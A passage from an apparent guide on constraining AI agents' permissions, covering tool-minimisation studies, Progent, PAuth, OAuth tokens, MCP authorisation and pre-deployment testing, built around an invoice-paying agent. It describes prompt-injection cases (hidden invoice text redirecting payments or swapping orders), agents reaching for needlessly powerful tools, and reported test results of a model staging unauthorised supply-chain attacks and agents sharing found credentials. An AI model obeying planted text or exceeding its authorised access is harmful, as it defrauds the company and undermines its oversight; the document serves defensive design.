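| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% | 76.5% | 69.1% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% | 73.0% | 53.5% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 3.3% |

Labels alone mostly changed the order in which agents tried their tools. By the original measure they cut Qwen3.5-397B's failures from 38.4% to 19.1%, but most of those agents went on to use a powerful tool later. The instruction helped some models a great deal but did not help Qwen3-8B. With both labels and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B finished 51.1% of tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. Claude's figures were low, but without help it completed only 19.9% of tasks, because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and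 reported the errors, which an accounts department might well prefer.

Training had mixed effects too. Yang and colleagues trained two small models with AgentAlign, an existing method for teaching agents to refuse harmful requests. One model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of needlessly powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The other model's use of such tools fell only slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%. Refusing harmful requests and choosing a tool no more powerful than a harmless task needs seem to be different skills.

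Yang and colleagues then trained models directly on the second skill. They first showed the models about 2,000 examples of good choices, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives a score. The base score was 1 for finishing with ordinary tools, 0.3 for failing to do so but trying every ordinary tool before any powerful one, and −1 for using a powerful tool too early. Qwen3-8B's failure rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics changed little. The training tasks were new but had the same design as the test, including the error that disappears on the second call, so the gain might be smaller in a real company.

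A failure rate of 27% is too high for a control over payments. The easier remedy is to give the invoice agent no administrator's tool, so it can't use one when the purchasing system is down.

### Why the check belongs outside the model

Instructions, labels and training are all meant to improve the model's decisions. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) object in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* that a prompt relies on the same model to read untrusted text and to enforce its own limits, so an injection that fools the model can also stop it from enforcing them.

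Their alternative is a proxy, a program that handles every exchange between the agent and the company's systems. The platform tells the proxy which agent is calling, so an agent cannot pose as another. The proxy translates the call into an action on a particular resource and looks up two policies. The owner of the data writes the first, which sets the most that any agent may do. The second applies to one agent and can only remove permissions. The proxy then refuses the call, holds it for a decision or passes it on, perhaps in a narrower form. Before the model reads the answer, the proxy deletes any records and fields the agent shouldn't see.

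Millstone and colleagues tested the proxy with four models on imitations of Jira, which tracks software projects, and ServiceNow, which handles IT support requests. They counted a violation if protected data reached the agent or appeared in its answer, or if a forbidden action went through. In the main comparison, agents with six data-handling rules in their prompt committed a violation in 57.6% of trials. With the proxy added, the rate was 0.2%.

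The comparison somewhat favors the proxy because it counts a violation even when protected data only reaches the model, and no prompt can prevent that when a system returns the whole record. Millstone and his co-authors work for Redpanda Data, which runs a fuller version of the proxy, and their test did not cover its controls for human approval. The comparison is still strong evidence that rules in a prompt protect data poorly.

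The proxy also reduced the share of trials in which agents did what the user asked, from 79.1% to 60.9%. But a stricter measure, which counts only useful work done without a violation, rose by about 22 percentage points, so many of the tasks that agents had finished before the proxy was added involved a violation. Even with the proxy, four final answers revealed a protected value that it had withheld but the agent had worked out.

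### AgenTRIM and hiding tools

The simplest external check changes the list of tools. AgenTRIM, by Betser and colleagues, restricts which tools the agent can see at each step. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, spell out a rule for a mechanism of the same kind. Whoever sets up the system writes a contract for each tool, stating what it needs before it can run, what it produces, how risky it is and what authorisation it requires. The software then looks for a sequence of tools $\pi$ that reaches the goal at the lowest score:

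$$\text{score}(\pi) = \sum_{t \in \pi} c_t + \lambda \sum_{t \in \pi} \text{risk}(t),$$

where $c_t$ is the cost of using tool $t$ (1 in their tests), and the risk is 0 for reading, 1 for a reversible change and 4 for an action that is irreversible or visible to outsiders. The operator chooses $\lambda$, which sets how many extra steps are worth taking to avoid a risk.

Suppose the invoice agent can pay a supplier either by sending the payment or by drafting it and adding it to a clerk's queue. With $\lambda = 2$, sending scores $1 + 2 \times 4 = 9$. Drafting and queuing takes two steps, one of them a reversible change, and scores $2 + 2 \times 1 = 4$. The software prefers the lower score, so it shows the drafting tool and hides the sending tool. With $\lambda = 0$, it would prefer sending, which scores 1 while drafting and queuing scores 2.

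A risky tool on the chosen path stays hidden until the required authorisation, such as a confirmed delivery, is present. That confirmation has to come from a trusted source, such as the warehouse system, so that no one can fake it with an invoice. If the agent sets it after reading "goods delivered" in an email, anyone who can email the agent can fake it. Iyer and Babu tested both cases. With trusted confirmations, injected instructions never produced a call to a hidden high-risk tool, and agents still finished the tasks that needed such tools. When injections could forge the confirmation, the defence failed. The absence of calls to hidden tools is partly true by construction, since the harness refuses calls to tools that aren't on the list.

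Hiding a tool does not control how an agent uses it once the tool appears. After the warehouse confirms the delivery, the agent can see the payment tool, and the tool list does not prevent it from paying €4,900 instead of €320.

### MiniScope and choosing among scopes

Many online services divide access into *scopes*, which are named permissions such as "read mail" or "send mail". Software requests them through OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on someone's account without their password. MiniScope, by Zhu and colleagues, selects scopes for an agent. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), it first works out which scopes contain others, then settles the remaining choices with an integer program, a method for finding the cheapest combination of yes-or-no decisions. In outline, such a program gives each scope $s$ a cost $c_s$, sets $x_s$ to 1 if the agent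 receives that scope and 0 otherwise, and solves

$$\min \sum_s c_s x_s \quad \text{so that at least one chosen scope covers each call the task needs.}$$

The service defines the scopes and refuses calls outside them, but a task may have more than one smallest sufficient scope. Suppose the invoice agent has to read order 4417, and the purchasing system offers one scope for all of this month's orders and another for everything about this supplier. Either would be enough, though both cover more than the one order the task needs, and neither contains the other. The choice depends on the weight assigned to each scope, so whoever sets the weights is judging which data matters more. *Incomparable Minima* notes that MiniScope's paper doesn't discuss whether only one solution has the lowest total weight. If two solutions tie, which data the agent can read might depend on an arbitrary detail of the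 software.

### Progent and rules about arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks both the tool an agent calls and the arguments it passes. A policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids one tool under stated conditions. For example, a rule might allow an agent to send a Slack message only if the recipient is Alice. Ordinary code compares every call with the rules. It blocks any call that a rule forbids, even if another rule allows it, and any call that no rule allows.

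People can write permanent rules that apply to every task. A language model writes the rules for each particular task and revises them as the agent learns more. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed:

1. From the request alone, the model writes a policy that allows one action: searching for Alice's email with that subject line.
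2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes permission to read mail, look up the Slack name and post on Slack. This is an expansion, so it needs approval.
3. The agent learns that the Slack name is "alice". The model restricts posting to that name, and Progent applies this at once because it only removes permissions.
4. One of the recent messages says to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If this fools the model, it proposes permission to send email. That is another expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

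The judgement about what counts as an expansion does not depend on a language model. Let $A(P)$ be the set of calls that policy $P$ allows. A new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P),$$

which means that the old policy already allowed everything the new one does. An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind, checks the condition. Replacing "pay supplier A" with "pay supplier B" would need approval, even though both policies allow a single payee.

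Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two sets of simulated tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, which has ten kinds of agent and five attack templates, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that agents did their legitimate tasks about as well with Progent as without it.

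In these tests, the approver accepted every expansion, so the approval step blocked nothing. Shi and colleagues chose this as a worst case, to represent a careless user. The improvement came from how well the model GPT-4o wrote the policies. The first policy, written before the agent had read anything untrusted, reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5% by itself. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how much a careful approver would add.

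Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write its policies. If the invoice company did the same with its own model and then fine-tuned it, the policies could change along with the agent's behaviour. The policies would still restrict the agent, but $L$, the most it can lose on an invoice, would depend partly on the model's weights. A company that wants to keep $L$ fixed should have people write the most important rules, or use a separate model to write policies and leave that model unchanged.

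### PAuth and exact operations

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, object to scopes because they cover a kind of action but not its details. If a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the bank can only check whether the agent may make transfers. A narrower scope, such as transfers up to $500, doesn't solve this, because it would still allow an agent told to pay $100 to pay $499. Sometimes nobody knows the right amount in advance, as when a user asks the agent to pay a quarter of what they owe.

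Their system, PAuth, treats the user's request itself as the authorisation, and has each service work out what the request implies:

1. The user writes a task, such as "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account". The services receive it directly, so the agent can't alter it.
2. A language model at Chase translates the task into the call that Chase should expect: a transfer to Citi of the Citi balance divided by four.
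3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $400 in a signed *envelope*, which records the value and where it came from. The agent can pass the envelope on but can't forge one.
4. The agent asks Chase to transfer $100. Chase checks the envelope, does the division and allows the payment. It would stop a transfer of $101, or of $100 to anyone else, and ask the user.

Sharma and colleagues built a test from 100 legitimate tasks and 634 malicious calls. The malicious calls changed an amount or a recipient, swapped one tool for another, or skipped a condition. PAuth accepted all 100 tasks and blocked all 634 malicious calls. Ordinary OAuth scopes let through every call that used the right tool with altered details.

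Perfect scores on a sample still leave some uncertainty. When an event never occurs in $n$ independent trials, its true rate could plausibly be as high as about $3/n$. For 100 legitimate tasks that is 3%, or up to 60 wrongly blocked invoices a month for the invoice company. The designers also wrote the malicious calls themselves, and a real attacker would look for cases they hadn't thought of.

The harder problem is that PAuth assumes every service runs a language model that translates tasks correctly, every task is unambiguous, and the user reviews each one carefully before submitting it. A bank is unlikely to rebuild its payment service for one customer's invoice agent. The company can still use the same idea within its own systems by taking the amount from its purchase order and the account from its supplier records. It shouldn't take either from the invoice, because the sender doesn't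 decide what the company owes.

### Stating what a task needs

Each of these mechanisms relies on a person or a model to specify what a task requires. The agent fails at legitimate work if the specification is too narrow, and an attacker can use the extra permissions if it is too broad.

People can list the permitted actions and resources for each task in advance, as researchers do in *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026). The model cannot add to the list, and the service checks every request against it. This suits an agent that does the same job 2,000 times a month, but not an office assistant that could be asked to do anything next.

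Progent starts with narrow permissions and requests more. On AgentDojo, only 6% of policy updates needed approval, which is a bearable number of interruptions. It is less clear whether people would refuse the requests they should. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite one vendor's report that users of its programming agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove that anyone was careless, but it isn't very reassuring either.

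They propose *elastic least privilege*, in which an agent holds a small baseline of permissions and borrows more when it needs them. The owner sets an outer boundary. Within it, the agent can take a permission for a limited time, and pays for it from a budget that refills steadily. The price per minute is

$$\rho = s \sum_g h_g w_g.$$

Here $w_g$ is the power of each borrowed permission $g$: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor $h_g$ starts at 1 and rises if the agent keeps making requests. The multiplier $s$ rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, which in the paper's example is untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to change or send things. $s$ is 1.5 when the agent has one of the three and 3 when it has two, and the system always refuses the third. Giving a permission back doesn't lower $s$, since the agent may retain what it read.

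Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a programming agent that has read comments from the public. Borrowing read access to a project's code uses $1.5 \times 1 = 1.5$ units of the agent's budget a minute. Borrowing read and write access uses $3 \times (1 + 3) = 12$ units a minute, because writing to a public project adds a second element of the forbidden combination. An agent that reads first, requests write access only when it has found the fault, and then gives both back uses 93 units. Requesting both for 20 minutes at the start would use 240. In a second scenario, an injected instruction tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent opens eight private projects before its budget runs short, but the system blocks it from publishing anything.

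This proposal is a design with a small simulation, and its designers chose the numbers to make its behaviour easy to see. They said the main uncertainty is whether agents respond to prices. The experiment with labelled tools, which shares three authors with this proposal, partly answers that question. Fixed labels without an enforced budget mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. A running cost backed by a budget might work better, but this has not yet been shown.

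The scheme fits the invoice agent badly in two ways. First, a budget limits how long an agent holds a permission, but a fraudulent payment takes only a second. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend separate approval for each use of a permission if its misuse can't be undone. The second and larger problem is the forbidden combination. The invoice agent reads text from outsiders, sees confidential prices and prepares payments, so the system would stop it on its first invoice. The company could approve an exception for each invoice, but that would mean 2,000 approvals a month. Or it could split the job, so that one session reads the invoice and passes a checked invoice number, order number and amount to another session that never sees the supplier's text. Splitting the job is better, but it works because someone has decided exactly which three values the task needs.

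Elastic least privilege therefore still requires the owner to state what a task needs, but the owner can describe an outer boundary instead of an exact list. This helps more with varied work than with repetitive work.

### A rule for one payment

The finance manager can write the invoice agent's rule by hand. This version is for tier 3 and adds a monthly limit of €60,000.

```
RULE for pay(invoice, order, amount)

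Look up in the company's own records:
    the purchase order
    the bank account on file for that order's supplier

Allow the payment only if ALL of these are true:
    the harness assigned this invoice to the current task
    the warehouse has recorded the delivery for this order
    amount equals the sum still owed on this order
    amount is under 500 euros
    nobody has already paid this invoice
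    this payment keeps the agent's monthly total within 60,000 euros

If allowed:      pay the account on file and record the payment
                 in a single step
If not allowed:  pay nothing and send the invoice to a clerk
                 with the reason
```

The payment system enforces the rule, and the agent has no permission to edit the rule or the records the rule relies on. If the agent could change purchase orders, it could make any amount satisfy the rule. The system has to pay the invoice and record the payment in a single step because otherwise two simultaneous calls could both go through before the invoice is marked as paid.

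A stationery supplier sends invoice 9021, for €320 of printer paper on order 4417. The harness assigns the invoice to a task. The agent reads it, looks up the order and calls `pay(9021, 4417, 320)`. The payment system finds that the paper arrived three days ago, that the company still owes €320 on the order and that nobody has paid the invoice. The agent has paid €41,200 so far this month. Every condition holds, so the payment system sends the money to the supplier's account on file.

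Now suppose the same invoice contains a line of white text, invisible to a person, saying that the supplier has changed banks and that the agent should pay €4,900 to a new account. Assume the model follows the instruction. It tries to include the new account number, but the tool has no field for one, so the harness rejects the call. It tries again with only the amount, and the payment system rejects the payment because the company owes €320 and the limit is €500. The thief gets nothing, and the clerk receives the invoice with a note that the agent tried to pay €4,900 on an order for €320. If the hidden text had instead told the agent to pay €320 twice, the second payment would have failed.

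A subtler injection gets through if the hidden line says that order 4430 has replaced order 4417. Order 4430 is a real order from the same supplier for €480 of toner. The warehouse recorded its delivery, but half the cartridges leaked, and the purchasing team is withholding payment while it argues with the supplier by email. The agent calls `pay(9021, 4430, 480)`, every condition holds, and the supplier receives the disputed €480. Adding a condition that the order isn't in dispute would fix this, provided that staff record disputes in the purchasing system. Shi and colleagues admit a similar limit for Progent, which can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs.

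The rule also can't make the agent act when it should. An injected line could cause the agent to file a genuine invoice as spam, and the supplier would go unpaid. The rule applies to only one tool, so it doesn't stop prices from leaking through another.

Wrongful refusals should be examined as carefully as attacks, and Surapani and colleagues call for measuring them. The rule requires an exact match, so an invoice with an added €8 delivery charge goes to the clerk. If 5% of invoices have such a charge, the clerk gets 100 extra invoices a month. The manager could allow a difference of up to 3%, which would let through the €8 charge on a €320 order, but a dishonest supplier could then add nearly €15 to every invoice just under the limit. The company can estimate both effects before it switches the rule on by running last year's invoices through each version. It would count how many genuine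 invoices each version refuses and how much overcharging each would have paid.

Fine-tuning the model on 10 July does not change any of these conditions, but it may make the agent more or less likely to conclude from a line of white text that one order has replaced another.

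## Giving the agent its own identity and credentials

The rule for paying invoice 9021 works only if the payment system can tell that the invoice agent is calling. The agent proves this with a *credential*, a secret or token that a system accepts as proof of who is calling and what the caller may do. The company could lend the agent a clerk's login, let it use a service account (an account for software) that several programs share, or give it an identity of its own. Suppose a clerk asks the agent to draft a €320 payment:

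| Arrangement | What the log shows | What a thief can do with the credential | How to shut the agent out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk's login | The clerk drafted the payment | Anything the clerk can do, including reading email | Change the clerk's password |
| A shared service account | The account drafted the payment | Anything that any program using the account can do | Change the secret in every program that uses it |
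| The agent's own identity | The agent drafted the payment for the clerk | Only what the agent can do | Disable one identity |

Lending an agent a person's login is quick. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the practice as common but criticizes it for leaving nobody accountable. If a payment goes missing, the clerk who lent the login can blame the agent, and the log can't show which of them was responsible. The same problem arises when someone runs an agent on their laptop under their own account.

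If several programs share an account separate from the clerk's, an investigator can rule out the clerk but can't tell which program acted. It is also harder to cut off just one program. If the payroll software uses the same secret as the invoice agent, changing the secret to block the agent also stops payroll until someone updates the payroll software. Microsoft warns that sharing secrets across agents makes revocation slow and incomplete.

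Microsoft recommends giving each agent a dedicated identity with a named human owner and a written purpose. It also recommends that each log entry record the agent, its role and permissions at the time, the resource, the action, the user the agent acted for, the time, and an identifier that links the agent's request to the resulting entries in other systems. A log of only the model's replies would not give an investigator enough information.

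A separate identity needs upkeep. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that the Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organisation, lists risks including identities that remain after their agents are gone and dormant credentials that someone else can exploit.

An agent with its own identity may still work for other people. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* distinguishes agents that act for a user, and should be limited by that user's permissions, from agents that start work on a schedule or in response to an event. The invoice agent does both, answering clerks' requests and processing invoices as they arrive. Suppose the agent is allowed to see supplier prices but a trainee isn't. If the agent uses its own permissions to answer the trainee's questions about prices, the trainee learns them, and the agent has become what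 security engineers call a confused deputy. When the agent works for someone, it should be able to do only what both it and that person are allowed to do.

### How OAuth delegates access

OAuth can enforce this. Suppose a clerk asks the agent to check the week's stationery invoices and add a note to any order that doesn't match:

1. The IT department registers the agent with the company's *authorisation server*, the program that issues tokens. The harness keeps a private key that proves it is the invoice agent.
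2. The harness asks the authorisation server for permission to read orders and add notes. The clerk logs in there and approves the request, so the agent never handles the clerk's password.
3. The server issues an *access token*, a signed message that names the clerk and the agent. It also states the *scope* (read orders and add notes), the *audience* (the purchasing system, which is the only system that should accept it) and the expiry time, ten minutes away.
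4. The harness attaches the token to each call. The purchasing system checks the signature, audience, expiry and scope before it responds.
5. The agent hands some of the reading to a sub-agent. The harness sends the token back to the authorisation server and asks for a new one for the sub-agent, which is called *token exchange*. The new token lets the sub-agent read orders for two minutes.

The harness could skip step 5 and give the sub-agent its own token, but then the sub-agent could add notes, and the log would attribute them to the invoice agent. Token exchange doesn't guarantee a narrower token either. The standard leaves that decision to the authorisation server, so the company has to configure a rule such as

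$$S_{\text{child}} \subseteq S_{\text{parent}} \cap S_{\text{sub-agent}}, \qquad E_{\text{child}} \leq E_{\text{parent}},$$

where each $S$ is a set of permitted actions and each $E$ an expiry time. If the parent token allows reading orders and adding notes, and the company lets the sub-agent read orders and attachments, the new token can allow only reading orders. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification that aims to carry these limits along a whole chain of people and agents.

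The audience matters because a dishonest service could otherwise take a token it receives and use it elsewhere. Restricting the audience doesn't stop a thief who copies the token in transit, because most access tokens are *bearer tokens*, which work for anyone who holds them. NIST recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, in which the harness also signs each request with its private key, so that a copied token is useless without the key. The harness should keep both the token and the key out of the model's prompt, because a prompt injection can't make a model reveal a secret it was never given.

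Many agents use a cruder credential, the API key. This is a fixed string that a service accepts from any caller, and it often never expires and gives access to everything the service offers. NIST notes that people leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Agents can find them there as easily as human thieves can. Biometric Update reports that during OpenAI's July test, the agents that attacked Hugging Face found working credentials for it and shared access information with one another.

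### The Drift token theft

Drift is an AI chat agent for sales teams, made by Salesloft. Companies using Drift connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. In August 2025, attackers stole the OAuth tokens that Drift used to reach those records. Kovalsky, an engineering director at the security company Netskope, writes that the tokens gave the attackers the same broad, rarely reviewed access that Drift used for its own work. The attackers copied data from more than 700 organisations and then searched it for more credentials.

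This was *standing access*, which stays active whether or not the agent has work to do. A rough bound shows what tighter tokens might have changed. If a token covers $N$ records and works for a further time $T$, a thief who copies $r$ records a second gets

$$\text{records copied} \leq \min(N,\; r \times T).$$

Suppose a thief steals a token that covers a million records and copies 100 records a second. If the token never expires, the thief has everything in less than three hours. If it expires ten minutes after the theft, the thief gets 60,000 records. If it covers only the 2,000 people who used the chat that week, the thief gets their 2,000 records in 20 seconds, and expiry hardly matters. These invented numbers suggest that narrowing a token's scope limits the loss more than shortening its life when the thief copies quickly.

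Short-lived access tokens also give limited protection if a thief steals a *refresh token*. Programs that need lasting access often hold one and exchange it for new access tokens when the old ones expire, and the thief can do the same until someone revokes it. Kovalsky doesn't say which kind of token the attackers took. In any case, a Drift customer could have restricted only its own token, and passwords found in the copied data would have kept working after the tokens expired.

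Limiting a token's scope and expiry doesn't help if attackers can forge tokens, because they can set both to whatever they like. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes how foreign attackers used a stolen signing key to make their own tokens and took more than 60,000 emails from one US agency. The company therefore has to protect the authorisation server's signing key more carefully than any single token.

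### Workload identity

In step 1, the harness stored a private key, and anyone who copies that key can request tokens as the agent. *Workload identity* removes the need to store a long-lived key. It identifies a workload, meaning a running program, through checks on the program as it runs. NIST suggests using SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), a standard for such identities, alongside OAuth. SPIRE is software that implements SPIFFE.

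When the harness starts, a SPIRE program on the same machine gets details about it from the operating system, such as which account started it and which software package it came from. SPIRE compares these details with a list that the company registered in advance. If they match, it gives the harness a short-lived, signed identity document and renews it for as long as the harness runs. The harness presents this document to the authorisation server, which then issues OAuth tokens as before.

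The company doesn't have to store a password in a configuration file, and a stolen identity document soon expires. But an attacker who controls the machine can still act as the harness, and SPIRE will identify the wrong program if the company's list is wrong.

### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project added its authorisation rules in stages. In March 2025 it introduced a framework based on OAuth 2.1 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). In June it required the client, the part of the harness that contacts a tool server, to name the intended server when requesting a token, so that a malicious server couldn't obtain tokens for other servers. In November it added step-by-step consent, which lets an agent start with permission to read and ask for permission to write only when a task needs it. This limits the agent's initial permissions, though NIST worries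 that people who see too many requests will click "allow" without thinking.

The latest version of the Model Context Protocol, dated 28 July 2026, requires a client to store the credentials it receives when registering with an authorisation server under that server's name, never use them with another server, and register again if the server changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Without these rules, a malicious tool server could send the client to a false authorisation server and collect the credentials. TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI* quotes Nate Barbettini, a contributor to the protocol, as saying that the release also makes explicit some OAuth practices that the earlier wording had left vague.

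These rules cover only part of the route to the data. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, from the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, describes deployments in which tool servers pass requests to other databases and services. Suppose the invoice agent presents a narrow token to a tool server, which then logs in to the purchasing system as an administrator. The purchasing log shows only the tool server, and a flaw in that server exposes every order. Microsoft recommends that each downstream system recheck the caller's role and scope on every call.

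The protocol also lets a server request more information from the user during a task, which could include a password. NIST notes that the protocol includes a warning against using this feature for sensitive information. A warning won't stop a malicious server, so the harness should block requests for sensitive information or the company should teach staff to refuse them.

### NIST's concept paper and what followed

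NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) proposed testing how well these standards fit agents. It published the draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), in February and took comments until 2 April. The draft consists mostly of questions. Should an agent keep the same identity or get a new one for each task? How should an organisation issue and revoke the agent's keys? How can it set least privilege for an agent whose actions it can't fully predict? If an agent combines data from several sources, how can a system tell whether the user may see the result?

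Booth and colleagues proposed a demonstration with commercial products, followed by a practice guide with worked examples. They were considering OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP, along with a standard for creating and removing accounts across systems. They suggested using agents for office work, security analysis and software development inside an organisation, and left out agents from untrusted outsiders.

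The centre received about 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Ryan Galluzzo, one of the paper's co-authors, said that respondents disagreed over whether to extend existing standards or start afresh, with more in favour of extending them. The centre also decided to cover consumer agents as well as those inside organisations. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* offers a summary of the comments and says that the centre will now review feedback on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.)

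On 27 October NIST published ten design principles, which Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises. Under these principles, an agent should have an identity distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should be unable to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and products don't yet meet all ten, and it hasn't yet published the practice guide. The invoice company needn't wait for the guide, because NIST said in an August post that short-lived tokens with a narrow scope and a fixed audience are already available.

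### The invoice agent's token

At tier 3, the agent pays small invoices without a request from a clerk, so its token carries the agent's own authority. The authorisation server could issue this one for invoice 9021:

```
Holder:         invoice agent, proved by a key the harness holds
Approved by:    finance manager, for tier 3
Audience:       payment system
Scope:          pay invoice 9021 once, under 500 euros
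Issued:         10:00
Expires:        10:05
```

Naming one invoice in the scope requires an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which the payment system would have to support. The harness fills in the invoice number before the model reads the invoice, so text hidden in the invoice can't change the number.

A thief who copies the token can't use it without the key. Someone who takes over the harness can request tokens for other invoices, but the payment system itself still enforces the monthly limit and pays only known suppliers for goods the warehouse has received. If the agent has already paid €41,200 this month, the thief can release at most €18,800 more. With the clerk's login, the thief could release larger payments too.

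A five-minute token should last long enough to process one invoice, and the harness can request another if the purchasing system is slow. The authorisation server should not issue any tokens after 31 July, when tier 3 expires.

If the finance manager sees something wrong and disables the agent's identity at 10:02, the authorisation server immediately stops issuing it new tokens. But a payment system that checks only the signature and expiry would accept the existing token until 10:05. The company can prevent this by having the payment system check with the authorisation server before each payment that the token is still valid. With about 95 invoices a working day, the extra load is trivial. Microsoft recommends rehearsing the shutdown, which would show whether the payment system makes this check.

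### What a valid token leaves unproved

When the company fine-tunes the model on 10 July, the harness and its key stay the same. A token issued on 12 July therefore has the same holder, scope and lifetime as one issued on 9 July, although a different model now chooses the tool calls. SPIRE might detect new harness software, but it may miss a change to the model because the weights may run on another machine or at an outside provider. Kantara calls it *identity drift* when an agent's capabilities change but its authorisation does not. The company could record the model version beside the agent's identity and disable the identity whenever the version changes, but this works only if someone reports the change.

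A token also can't show that a particular action is wise. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent with a valid token may still lack authority for a specific request. If hidden text led the agent to pay for the disputed toner under invoice 9021, the token would allow the payment, and the log would record it as a permitted payment by the invoice agent.

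## Judging what a pre-deployment evaluation shows

The company can't tell from the invoice agent's token how the agent's model will behave, so it has to rely on tests. It can run some itself, and the model's developer or a government institute may have published results from others. These tests measure different things, and a reassuring score may have little relevance to the permission the company is deciding whether to grant.

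### Four kinds of test

| Kind of test | What testers measure | What it helps the company decide |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Whether the agent can do a task at all, including a harmful one such as finding security flaws | Whether it can do the job, and how strong the limits around it must be |
| Tendency to exceed instructions | How often it does something nobody authorised, with no attacker involved | How closely a clerk should supervise it |
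| Resistance to prompt injection | How often planted text changes what it does | Whether it may read outsiders' text while it holds a permission worth misusing |
| Strength of safeguards | How often a harmful request or action gets past the refusals and filters around the model | How much of the remaining risk those safeguards can carry |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's flagship model, has separate sections on jailbreaks (prompts that a user writes to make a model break its rules), prompt injection, obeying restrictions and dangerous capabilities.

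A customer can easily judge a model by the wrong number. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers Reflection's first model whose weights anyone can download. Its summary reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Those figures matter to a company that lets the public type anything. The invoice company's clerks only ask about invoices, so the company should look instead at the report's chapter on prompt injection. Yang and colleagues found that a model that refuses harmful requests well may still use needlessly powerful tools.

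The results can also depend on one another. A weak model may pass an injection test only because it isn't capable enough to carry out the planted instruction, in which case a more capable replacement could fail the same test.

### Why a more capable model may need tighter limits

The gym and Medicare cases suggested that capable agents are better at finding gaps in the limits placed on them. OpenAI's release rules reflect a similar concern, requiring stronger safeguards when a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach this level.

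The next release followed the same pattern. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI tested its models on recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine. GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI then tightened the default restrictions, and it admits that the new models are less useful than the old one for permitted security work. In tests by the security firm Irregular, however, no model broke into a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges.

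The invoice company's permission list works only if the software enforcing it has no flaw that the agent can find. Matching invoices needs no skill at breaking into browsers, but even a cheaper model may have that skill. GPT-6.2 Sol, the lighter model that OpenAI sells for everyday work, succeeded in 50.5% of attempts on the same test. Withholding any tool that runs commands or opens arbitrary websites would be more effective than choosing a cheaper model.

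### Tests with the safeguards removed

Governments now test some models before release. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has been building its evaluation team since November 2023. An early account from UK AISI describes several pre-deployment tests and the start of joint testing with its US counterpart. The institute also belongs to a ten-member international network. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its first guidance in July 2026, covering how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and get the best performance from a model. The network plans to pay particular attention to agents in its next round.

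Testers often switch off a model's safeguards when they want to know the worst it could do, because a refusal would hide the ability they are looking for. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that UK AISI found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. These attacks tamper with software that other organisations install. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rate as 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and says the testers had turned off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the separate programs that detect and block hacking.

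The model attempted an attack in 29.2% of the scenario's runs with safeguards off. This figure doesn't measure how often the product attacks anyone, because the scenario gave the model an opportunity that most users never would, and the product comes with the classifiers switched on. If the classifiers stopped 99% of such attempts, about 0.3% of runs in the same scenario would end in an attack. Estimating that rate requires measuring the safeguards as well as testing the model without them.

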